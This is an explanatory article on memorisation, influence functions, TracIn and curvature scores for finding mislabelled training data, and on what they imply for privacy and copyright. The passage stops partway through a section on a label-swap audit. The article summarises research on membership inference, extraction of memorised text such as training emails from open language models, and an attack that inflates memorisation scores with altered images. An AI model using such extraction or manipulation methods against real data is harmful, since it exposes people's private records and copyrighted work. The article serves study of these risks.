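# Finding mislabelled and memorised training examples with influence and memorisation scores, and what the scores imply for privacy and copyright

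## What memorisation, influence and extraction mean

A model memorises a training example when it stores information about that particular example, rather than only patterns that many examples share. An image classifier has memorised a label if it classifies a blurred photograph as "otter" only because its training set included that photograph with that label. A language model has memorised text if it continues the first line of a song with the rest of the lyric, word for word.

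A memorisation score measures how much a model's success on a training example depends on having trained on it. An influence score measures how much training on one example changes the model's behaviour, on that example or on other inputs. Since the 1970s, statisticians have studied how much one data point changes a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017) extended the idea to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Engineers now use such scores to look for wrong labels and planted data. The scores also matter for privacy and copyright, because a model that has stored a medical note or a chapter of a novel might reproduce it for a stranger, though a high score does not show whether it will.

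A training example is an item that a model learns from. For a classifier, it is an input, such as a photograph, and a label, which is the answer the model should give. For a language model, it is a passage of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer at each position is the next token. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how badly the model predicts an example. It is close to zero when the model gives the right answer a high probability, and large when the model confidently gives a different answer. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training.

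### The memorisation score

The definition that most later work builds on compares two kinds of training run. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, state it for an example i with a given label as

mem(i) = P(model predicts the label, i included in training) − P(model predicts the label, i left out)

Each probability is the share of training runs that produce a model that labels the example correctly. Training starts from random parameters, so runs on the same data give slightly different models, and some may get the example right while others miss it. Suppose 98% of models trained with a photograph predict its label, but only 5% of models trained without it do. The score is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, so almost all of the success on that photograph comes from having trained on it. For a typical image the figures might be 0.99 and 0.97, which give a score of only 0.02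 because models can learn to label it from the rest of the data.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. It can belong to an example that models get right whether or not they trained on it, or to one that they usually get wrong either way. An accuracy of 0.20 with the example in the training set and 0.15 without it gives a score of only 0.05. Near-duplicates cause a more serious problem. If the training set holds two copies of a passage, leaving out one leaves the other in place, so both score close to zero even if the model has stored every word. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) record a disagreement over this in *SoK*, a survey of the field. Some data valuation researchers have criticised the measure for missing duplicates. Others defend this property because it makes the measure suited to finding rare memorised items, though it also means that the measure can miss a much-copied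 song lyric that the model has memorised.

Usynin and colleagues also separate memorisation from overfitting, which is when a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting is measured as an average over a whole dataset, so it cannot be traced to individual examples. Memorising particular examples can even improve accuracy on new data, if those examples are rare and the new data contain similar ones.

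The definition's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Feldman and Zhang estimate that applying it directly to a dataset of 50,000 examples, with an error below 0.1 on each score, would take millions of training runs. They reduced the computation by leaving out many examples at once. Even this method requires a lot of computation for large language models, which *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) gives as the reason for the many competing definitions. One of these, counterfactual memorisation, also compares results with and without an example, measuring how a model's performance on a passage of text differs when that passage is in the training data.

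### The influence function

Influence, the more general idea, is the change in a chosen model behaviour caused by adding, removing or reweighting one training example. If the chosen behaviour is the model's loss on that same example, it is called self-influence. The memorisation score is the equivalent for the model's accuracy on that example.

An influence function estimates influence from gradients and the curvature of the loss, without retraining. Koh and Liang's derivation starts from a model whose parameters θ minimise the average loss R over n training examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

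R(θ) + ε × loss(z, θ)

The extra weight pulls on the parameters, and they settle at a slightly different minimum. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on z, and Δ for the shift in the parameters. At the old minimum the gradient of R was zero. After a small shift it is approximately HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R and describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum the total gradient must again be zero:

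HΔ + ε g(z) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g(z)

It remains to read the change in whatever behaviour is of interest. For the loss on another input q, whose gradient is g(q), the change is the product of that gradient with the shift, or −ε g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z). The ᵀ only turns a column of numbers on its side so that the multiplication gives a single number. Removing z altogether amounts to setting ε to −1/n. Therefore

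rise in the loss on q if z is removed ≈ (1/n) g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Setting q to z and dropping the factor 1/n, which all examples share, gives the self-influence, gᵀH⁻¹g. Under the assumptions of the derivation, it is never negative, so removing an example cannot improve the model's loss on that example. The influence of one example on a different one can be positive or negative, and sign conventions vary. Koh and Liang's formula keeps the minus sign from upweighting, so a positive value in it marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

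As an example of the formula, consider a model with a single parameter θ, fitted to the five values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each value x. The best θ is the average, 2. Here H equals 1 and the gradient is θ − x, so the self-influence of the outlier is (2 − 6)² = 16, and that of each of the others is 1. Dividing 16 by n = 5 predicts that removing the 6 will raise the loss on it by 3.2. Actual retraining moves θ to 1 and raises that loss from 8 to 12.5, a rise of 4.5. The estimate ranks the examples correctly but understates the rise, because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the training set, and removing one example in five is a large change.

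In larger models, the inverse Hessian has a real effect on an example's influence. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. An example has little influence if fitting it would shift the parameters in a direction that worsens predictions for many other examples, because the loss on those examples limits the shift. The parameters can move a long way to fit an example when the move hardly affects the rest.

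Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters on a small network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged. They added a constant to the curvature to keep the calculation stable, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual remedy for bigger networks, which replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and adds a similar constant. It is disputed how well influence functions work on these networks. Usynin and colleagues cite several studies in which influence functions predicted the results of actual retraining poorly, and did worse as networks grew larger and deeper. They recommend retraining wherever the computing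 budget allows it, though it seldom does for a model with billions of parameters.

### TracIn

Another estimate avoids the Hessian by following training as it happens. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced it under the name TracIn. When training takes one step on example z, with learning rate η, the parameters move by −η g(z). The loss on another input q then falls by roughly η g(z) · g(q), a product that is large when the two gradients point the same way. Adding these products over the saved checkpoints, numbered k, gives

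TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(z) · gₖ(q)

If z is used in both places, this becomes TracIn's version of self-influence, Σₖ ηₖ ‖gₖ(z)‖², which sums the squared lengths of the example's gradient, each weighted by the learning rate.

The method needs only gradients and the checkpoints that most training runs already save. Its weakness is that it skips the training steps between checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that using selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint also matters. On a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full step-by-step score better than the last one did. By the end of training, the loss has flattened and the gradients have shrunk, so there is little left to measure.

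TracIn also measures something different from the influence function. It credits an example with the improvement made at the training steps that used it, even if other examples could have produced the same improvement. Two near-duplicates therefore each get credit, although removing either one would change almost nothing. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes between influence methods arise because the methods measure different things, so two methods can disagree about which examples matter and both be correct. They say an influence score has no fixed meaning until one specifies the behaviour, the change to the data, and the training process that produces a model from the changed data. On a clothing-image classifier simple enough for near-exact calculation, they found that ranking examples by the inverse-Hessian response gave nearly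 uncorrelated results with ranking them by a single gradient step.

### Why a wrong label scores high

If an annotator labels a photograph of a cat as "dog", every other cat in the dataset pushes the model towards "cat" for an image like this, and only the photograph itself pushes it towards "dog". Models trained without the photograph will almost never predict "dog" for it, but a network large enough to fit all its training data will do so once the photograph is included, so the memorisation score is close to 1.

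Gradient-based scores also pick out mislabelled examples. In logistic regression, the simple two-class model that Koh and Liang use for illustration, the gradient on an example grows with the probability that the model gives to the class other than its label. The model keeps favouring that other class for a mislabelled example as long as the rest of the data outweighs it, so the gradient stays large. TracIn adds up the squared size of the gradient across checkpoints, which gives the example a high score. Garima and colleagues call such examples strong "proponents" of themselves, strong because they are outliers and proponents because training on them lowers their own loss.

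A correctly labelled but unusual picture can score high for the same reason. The only hairless cat in the dataset also lacks support from the other examples, and Usynin and colleagues point out that a useful rarity is statistically indistinguishable from an error during training. A high score is therefore a reason for a person to check the example, but a poor reason to delete it unseen. Self-influence is good at finding isolated mistakes but can miss repeated ones. If annotators marked every hairless cat "dog", the wrong labels would support one another, so removing any one of them would change little and all of them would score low.

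### Grading a list of flags

A score only ranks examples. To test the ranking, researchers need examples whose true status they already know, often because they corrupted some labels themselves. Two common measures, precision and recall, depend on the cut-off above which examples are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly mislabelled (or memorised), and recall is the share of all mislabelled (or memorised) examples that are flagged. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 500 wrong labels, and a reviewer who checks the 1,000 highest-scoring examples finds 400 of them. Precision is 40% and recall is 80%. Checking 1,000 random examples would find about 50 errors, a precision of 5%. The reviewer therefore finds about eight times as many errors by using the score, even though most of the flagged examples are labelled correctly.

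The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers the entire ranking, it can hide how accurate the highest scores are. A privacy attack that identified a hundred people with near certainty and guessed at random about a million others would have an AUC barely above 0.5, despite the harm to those hundred people's privacy.

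### Memorised, recognisable, extractable

People arguing about private or copyrighted text tend to confuse three separate facts: that a model has memorised a passage, that an observer can tell the passage was in the training data, and that somebody can extract it.

Membership inference means using a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. The stronger attacks train reference models, which resemble the target model but learn from different samples of the data, and compare how models trained with and without the record behave on it. A positive result can do harm even if the model reveals none of the record's text. For example, if all the training records came from patients of one clinic, knowing that a person's record was included can reveal their diagnosis.

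Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised training passage word for word or nearly so. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use memorisation more broadly, to cover any means of reconstructing training data from the model, including direct inspection of its parameters. Outputting a long and distinctive training passage is strong evidence that the model has memorised it, because the passage can only have come from the parameters. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) put this as "regurgitation implies memorization" in *The Files are in the Computer*.

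The reverse inferences fail by a wide margin. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of reference models to run one of the strongest known attacks. Its AUC stayed below 0.7 against language models trained in the ordinary way. Of the 1,000 passages with the highest membership scores for a model of 140 million parameters, 713 had been in the training data, a precision of 71.3% compared with about 50% for guessing. Recall was tiny because the training set held some 7 million examples. They estimated that the easiest of the 713 passages to extract would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

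This result looks odd beside *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, which describes memorisation scores, membership inference and extraction as "one family of comparisons" that differ in their reference point and decision rule. The difference in reference point is enough to explain it. Membership inference uses the ratio of the target model's probability for a passage to the reference models' probability, while extraction depends on the target's probability itself. If the reference models give a 50-token passage an average probability of 0.30 per token and the target gives it 0.36, the target's probability for the whole passage is about 9,000 times higher, which is a strong hint that the passage was in its training data. Yet the probability that the target will produce the passage is still below one in 10²².

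Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that failure to extract a passage is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Models do not memorise everything, and a given procedure will miss much of what they do memorise. Outputting training text does not always count as extraction, either. The researchers prompted OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, to repeat passages included in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and then 3,000 from outside it. It copied both sets equally well, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorisation. A model may also produce very short or predictable passages without having memorised them, so an extraction claim about such passages needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data.

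### How many tries extraction takes

A language model produces text one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product:

P(passage) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A single pass of the known passage through the model gives all the token probabilities, so calculating this figure doesn't require generating any text.

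One chance in 200 sounds safe until somebody asks repeatedly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turn the single-try probability p into a number of tries. The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that up to a target s requires

n ≥ log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

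For the passage above, with s set at 90%, n is 446. The table repeats the calculation for other token probabilities.

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 tokens | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.0052 | 446 |
| 0.8 | 0.000014 | about 161,000 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The range is so wide that "extractable" means little unless the number of tries is stated. The usual test allows only one. It gives the model the start of a training passage, picks the most likely token at every step, and checks whether the continuation matches. Hayes and colleagues show how this test can miss extractable passages. In one case with Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the most likely token was correct for 36 tokens in a row. At the next position the correct token was only the second most likely, so the continuation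 diverged from the passage. With random sampling, which most deployed systems use, the model would produce the passage 16.2% of the time, or about once in six tries.

The one-try test extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron training emails from the smaller Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with unlimited tries could produce at most 9.04%. Because a model might produce any email by luck given enough tries, the same measurement was repeated on 10,000 emails that the model had not trained on. After 500,000 tries, 0.3% of those would have appeared with 90% probability, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

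Hayes and colleagues do not set a number of tries, n, that counts as a realistic threat, because the answer depends on what is at stake. An attacker looking for a phone number can check each candidate by dialling it, and so can tolerate many wrong guesses. A company that limits how often customers may query its model also limits n. Any such number applies to only one prompt and one sampling method, and a different prompt can make the same passage far easier or harder to extract.

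## Scoring every image in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by retraining without it

Feldman and Zhang computed memorisation scores for the standard image collections MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (50,000 small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.27 million photographs in 1,000 classes). To avoid retraining once for each left-out image, they trained each model on a random 70% of the images and used every model to score every image.

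The CIFAR-100 scores come from 4,000 trained networks. Each photograph was in the training set of about 2,800 of them and missing from the other 1,200. Its score is the share of the first group that labels it correctly minus the share of the second group that does. The same networks provide scores for all 50,000 photographs, so the number of training runs depends on how precise the scores need to be rather than the size of the dataset. The ImageNet scores took 2,000 networks. Each network made 100 passes through the data at half an hour per pass, which adds up to about 11 years of continuous work for one machine with eight graphics processors.

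Leaving out 30% of the images at a time also changes the score a little. Two identical photographs with the same label would both score zero under strict leave-one-out. With 30% left out, each photograph's duplicate is missing from 30% of the training sets. If a network can label the pair correctly only after training on at least one of them, each scores about 0.3. This method therefore detects some memorisation of duplicates, but still understates it.

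About 32% of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more, and 36% of the CIFAR-100 images scored above 0.25. High scores were much rarer on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near zero were typical examples of their class, while those near 1 were unusual, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang judged this by eye and did not count the wrong labels, so their experiment does not show what fraction of high-scoring images are mislabelled.

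Retraining without the 32% of ImageNet images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. If the high-scoring images had been mostly mislabelled, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random images did.

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) complicates this result. It used an influence function to estimate the self-influence of ImageNet images, and found that removing the lowest-ranked images hurt accuracy more than removing the highest-ranked ones. The two results are hard to compare, because they use different scores and Feldman and Zhang's baseline was a random sample, but together they suggest that ordinary images matter at least as much for accuracy as odd ones.

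### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, had already given a reason to expect memorised images to be useful. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, cover many species, photographed in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare (the "long tail"), so some of the rare ones appear exactly once in a sample. A classifier that can't infer the label of such an image from the rest of the data must either memorise the label or get that kind of image wrong.

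Whether storing the label is worthwhile depends on how rare the subpopulation is. If it makes up about one in n of all images, similar images will probably turn up later, and the stored label will help with them. If it is a thousand times rarer than that, they almost certainly won't. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so storing the useful rare labels means storing the useless ones too.

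Feldman turned this into a lower bound. Write α for the frequency of a subpopulation. On average, a learning algorithm's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ for every once-seen example that it fails to fit, where

τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and E is an average over the spread of frequencies in the data. The chance of seeing a subpopulation exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is simply the average frequency of the subpopulations that turn up once.

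Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and a sample of 50,000, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the sample consists of one-offs. With ten equally common classes, a guess is right one time in ten, so a classifier that did not memorise the one-offs would get about 15% of its training sample wrong. Multiplying 0.15 by 0.47 gives a loss of about 7 percentage points of accuracy, which is large compared with the best possible classifier's error of about 15% in this example.

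The argument applies only partly to wrong labels. A mislabelled one-off image is worth memorising as long as its label is still the most likely guess. When a mislabelled image is of a common kind, many similar images have the correct label, so memorising the mislabelled one is unnecessary and can do harm. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), adds that memorising errors may lower accuracy when the share of wrong labels is high, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

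Experiments that suppress memorisation give mixed results. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image a random tag and penalised the network whenever a small added layer could recover the tag from its internal features. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100, with a different kind of network, even a light penalty lowered it. The ImageNet result shows that reducing memorisation can sometimes improve accuracy. It does not show that the high-scoring images there are dispensable, because the penalty discourages any feature that distinguishes one image from another. By contrast, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples also helps models handle new combinations of rare features.

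### Telling a rare image from a wrong label

The long-tail argument implies that deleting every image with a high memorisation score would remove useful rare images along with mislabelled ones. The networks that Feldman and Zhang trained can help separate the two. A training image's influence on a test image is the difference in how often networks trained with and without the training image classify the test image correctly, so measuring it requires no further training. Usynin and colleagues point out that useful rare images, unlike mislabelled ones, strongly improve the prediction on at least one test image.

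Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images with the same label in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet and 1,015 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet pairs included 1,462 different test images, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on just one training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations with a single representative.

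Removing the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorising one of these training images helped almost entirely by letting the model classify one or two similar test images correctly.

Some of that benefit is an artefact of data collection. In pairs with an influence above 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or shots from the same series, and recognising those has little practical value. But more than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these were separate photographs of similar-looking things.

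The check has low recall for finding good images that should be saved from deletion. The 1,641 pairs can involve at most 1,641 training images, but about 400,000 ImageNet images scored 0.3 or more, so more than 99% of the high-scoring images are not paired with any test image. Many of these may be rare, correctly labelled images with no similar image among the 50,000 test images. The check can also make a mislabelled training image appear useful if a similar test image has the same wrong label, because it requires the two labels to match but not to be correct.

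### The same test on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the main steps with text classifiers on three tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They adjusted only the last few layers of a small pretrained language model and estimated self-influence with an influence function instead of retraining thousands of times.

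The film reviews came with sentiment labels for individual phrases, so Zheng and Jiang could measure how typical a review was instead of relying on their own judgement. On average, 23% of the phrases in negative reviews were positive, compared with 36% in the highest-scoring tenth of those reviews and 15% in the lowest-scoring tenth. Positive reviews showed the opposite pattern. One of the highest-scoring negative reviews describes "a monumental achievement in practically every facet of inept filmmaking". Its label is correct, but words such as "achievement" usually appear in positive reviews. When Zheng and Jiang broke the scores down by word, misleading words like this tended to contribute the most.

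Removing the top 30% of film reviews lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The effects are small, but they are in the same direction as Feldman and Zhang's results with images, even though the type of data and the way of estimating the score were different. The reviews at the very top of the ranking were also correctly labelled.

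### Curvature, a score from one training run

Few people can train thousands of networks to check a dataset. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, and most of the memorisation was in those layers.

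*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) proposed a score that needs just one training run. It measures how sharply the loss curves when an image's pixels change slightly, whereas the Hessian in an influence function describes curvature with respect to the model's parameters. The loss is fairly flat around a typical image, because similar images have the same label. If the network has memorised an image as an exception, its decision boundary bends closely around that image and the curvature is high.

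To estimate it, the researchers nudge every pixel up or down at random by a tiny amount, h, and see how much the gradient changes:

curvature(x) ∝ average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here L is the loss, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s. The average is over ten patterns and every pass through the training data. Averaging over the passes matters because the curvature around training images rises at first, then falls as the network becomes very confident about them.

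Garg and colleagues compared the results with Feldman and Zhang's published scores and found a cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.75. The baseline is lower for lopsided lists like these, but still well above zero. Still, some agreement is more than other scores that take little compute achieve. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) found no correlation on CIFAR-100 between memorisation scores and three measures of an example's difficulty or importance, one of which counts how often during training the network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly.

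In a more direct test, the researchers changed between 1% and 10% of the labels to other classes chosen at random, trained a network until it fitted all the training data, and checked whether the relabelled images had the highest curvature. For comparison, they ran confident learning, which flags a label when models trained on other parts of the data confidently predict a different class.

| Dataset | Labels changed | AUC, curvature | AUC, confident learning |
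|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| MNIST | 10% | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.974 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.909 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.843 | 0.846 |

Curvature has a clear lead on the photographs when errors are rare but loses it when they are common. Even when it does well, a reviewer has to check many correctly labelled images to find the wrong ones. With 1% of the CIFAR-100 labels changed, 500 labels are wrong and 49,500 are correct, and curvature's AUC of 0.909 means that the average wrong label ranks below about 4,500 correctly labelled images. Real errors are probably harder to find than these, since annotators tend to confuse similar classes and a random swap usually produces an absurd label.

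Curvature also revealed a labelling fault that Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed. Among the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels, such as one photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby", as did 45 of the top 100 on ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang's scores missed these pairs partly because of the 70% scheme. When both copies are in the training set, a network can fit only one of the labels, so the average score for the pair cannot exceed 0.65. The duplicates ranked highest by curvature only when the researchers switched off weight decay, a standard penalty that discourages memorising, and they recommend running the method both with and without it.

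Garg and colleagues say they do not claim curvature is the best way to find wrong labels, and they advise using it alongside other checks. Their evidence supports that caution. The next section covers methods that find wrong labels with an already trained classifier.

### The link to privacy

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) connects both scores to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. Adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

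The limit on the memorisation score follows in two steps. Let p be the probability that a model labels an image correctly when it trained on that image, and q the probability when it did not. The guarantee requires p ≤ e^ε q, so q is at least e^(−ε) p. The score, p − q, is then at most p(1 − e^(−ε)), and since p cannot exceed 1,

memorisation score ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

With ε = 0.1, no image can score above 0.095. With ε = 1 the limit is 0.63, and with ε = 10 it is 0.99995, which is no limit in practice. Ravikumar and colleagues tested the limit on the 500 CIFAR-100 images with the highest published scores, training 240 private models with ε between 1 and 50. The average score rose with ε but stayed well below the limit.

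The theorem shows that a strong privacy guarantee forces every score down, but low scores do not guarantee privacy, because they describe one dataset and only the predicted labels. Feldman and Zhang point out that a model that cannot memorise loses the most accuracy on the subpopulations with the fewest examples, which may be minorities among the people in the data.

The researchers also proved that curvature, plus a constant, sets an upper limit on the memorisation score, but this limit can be too high to be informative. One term in the constant is about four times the number of training images multiplied by the model's generalisation gap, measured as a fraction of the maximum loss. With 50,000 images and a gap of 1%, that term alone is about 2,000, while the score cannot exceed 1. The support for using curvature therefore comes from experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues grouped images by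 memorisation score and found that the highest curvature in each group rose roughly in a straight line with the score, except at the extremes. This trend across groups does not show how reliably curvature ranks individual images.

A high score in an image classifier mainly indicates a risk of membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether an image was in the training data. For example, a photograph scores 0.93 if models label it correctly 98% of the time when trained with it and 5% of the time when trained without it. A correct label is then about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. The score is no evidence that anyone could recover the photograph itself, because the classifier outputs only labels.

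### Raising a score on purpose

Researchers have proposed using influence scores to price datasets sold in online markets, because scores that identify the images a model depends on seem to measure those images' value. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, tested whether a dishonest seller could inflate such scores.

The seller can change only the images they are selling, not the labels, and doesn't know how the market computes its scores or what other sellers' data look like. In the most effective of the four attacks, the seller treats each image as a matrix of pixel values and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix, rescaled so that a network can process it. The result no longer looks like the original but keeps its label, such as "7" or "truck". A model trained on the altered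 image can learn that label, but models trained on ordinary images are unlikely to predict it, so the score is high.

With ten altered images and a standard image network, the attack added 0.62 to an average score of 0.01 on MNIST, and 0.43 to an average of 0.23 on CIFAR-10. These scores came from 100 models per run, far fewer than Feldman and Zhang used. The attack also raised scores that take less compute. With 100 altered images and another standard network, the altered images rose from around the middle of the curvature ranking to the 99th percentile on MNIST and the 78th on CIFAR-10. On a score based on the model's confidence during training, they rose above the 99th percentile on both datasets. A score based on membership inference also rose, but less consistently.

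The attack weakens as the seller alters more images. With 1,000 altered images, the gain in memorisation score fell to 0.20 on MNIST and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, probably because the altered images begin to form their own subpopulation, so a model can predict some of them from the others. A buyer who monitored only test accuracy would notice little. With 1,000 altered CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.8% without the attack.

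Do and colleagues argue against relying on people to spot and reject the altered images, because manual inspection does not scale to large datasets and images that look meaningless to people can still be useful for training. Their argument holds for a market that pays automatically, but it is weaker for a buyer who inspects the highest-scoring images before paying, because a successful attack puts the altered images at the top of that list. Training with differential privacy would also help, since the limit of 1 − e^(−ε) applies to altered images as well, but the limit is useful only when ε is small, which usually reduces accuracy.

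A seller paid by memorisation score could earn more simply by mislabelling ordinary photographs, because wrong labels raise the score. Buyers would do better to pay for measured improvement on test images that they have chosen and kept secret, though they would lose one advantage of the memorisation score, which needs no agreed test set. Someone auditing a model for memorised material has to worry about scores being manipulated downwards. Under the 70% scheme, adding two exact copies of an image that would otherwise score 1 lowers its score to about 0.09, although the model has memorised its label at least as well as before.

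## Finding wrong labels in a classifier that has already learned them

To test whether self-influence finds wrong labels, Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails that users had marked as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then ranked the emails by self-influence and simulated a reviewer who worked down the list and corrected every flipped label. Over 40 repeats, this repaired the dataset with fewer checks than reviewing the emails in random order or from highest loss to lowest.

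Garima and colleagues ran the same kind of test with TracIn, using a larger network and more plausible errors. They trained a model on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, then gave 10% of the 50,000 training images the wrong label that this model rated most likely. A new network trained on the corrupted set reached 99.6% accuracy on its training labels, so it had learned at least 96% of the wrong ones. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking still contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for an influence function. A reviewer who checked those 10,000 TracIn-ranked images would find more than 4,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in 10,000 images chosen at random.

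TracIn had an advantage in this comparison because it used checkpoints from throughout training, while the influence function used only the finished network. Different checkpoints also caught different errors. The ranking from epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) put more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and the ranking from epoch 150 put more mislabelled trucks there. Someone who takes over a trained model often receives no checkpoints, and wrong labels are much harder to find with the finished network alone.

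### Why self-influence fades

The gradient on an example is proportional to an error signal, which for the labelled class is 1 minus the probability the model gives the label. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the model might give "dog" a probability of 0.02 early in training, so the error signal is 0.98. Once the model has learned the label, the probability might be 0.99 and the error signal 0.01. If nothing else changes, the gradient is 98 times smaller. Self-influence at a single checkpoint depends on the square of the gradient, so it shrinks by a factor of 98², or about 9,600.

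Once the model has learned a wrong label, the mislabelled picture and a correctly labelled picture of a dog both have an error signal of about 0.01, so their scores are similar. The loss becomes less useful for finding wrong labels for the same reason. TracIn works better when it sums over checkpoints, because the mislabelled picture has large gradients at the early ones, before the model has learned the wrong label.

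### The label-swap audit

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) recover much of the lost signal from the trained network. Their method discards the size of the gradient and keeps only how it is spread over the parameters.

This works because the gradient for each weight is the product of the activation that enters the weight, which reflects what is in the picture, and the error signal that comes back to it, which depends on the label. Suppose two weights receive activations of 3 and 1. With an error signal of 0.98, their gradients are 2.94 and 0.98. If learning the label reduces the error signal to 0.01, the gradients shrink to 0.03 and 0.01, but the first weight still accounts for 75% of the total and the second for 25%.

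The audit starts by computing the gradient g(y) for an example with its given label y, in four of the network's later blocks of layers. It then takes absolute values and divides by their sum:

q(y) = |g(y)| / (sum of the entries of |g(y)|)

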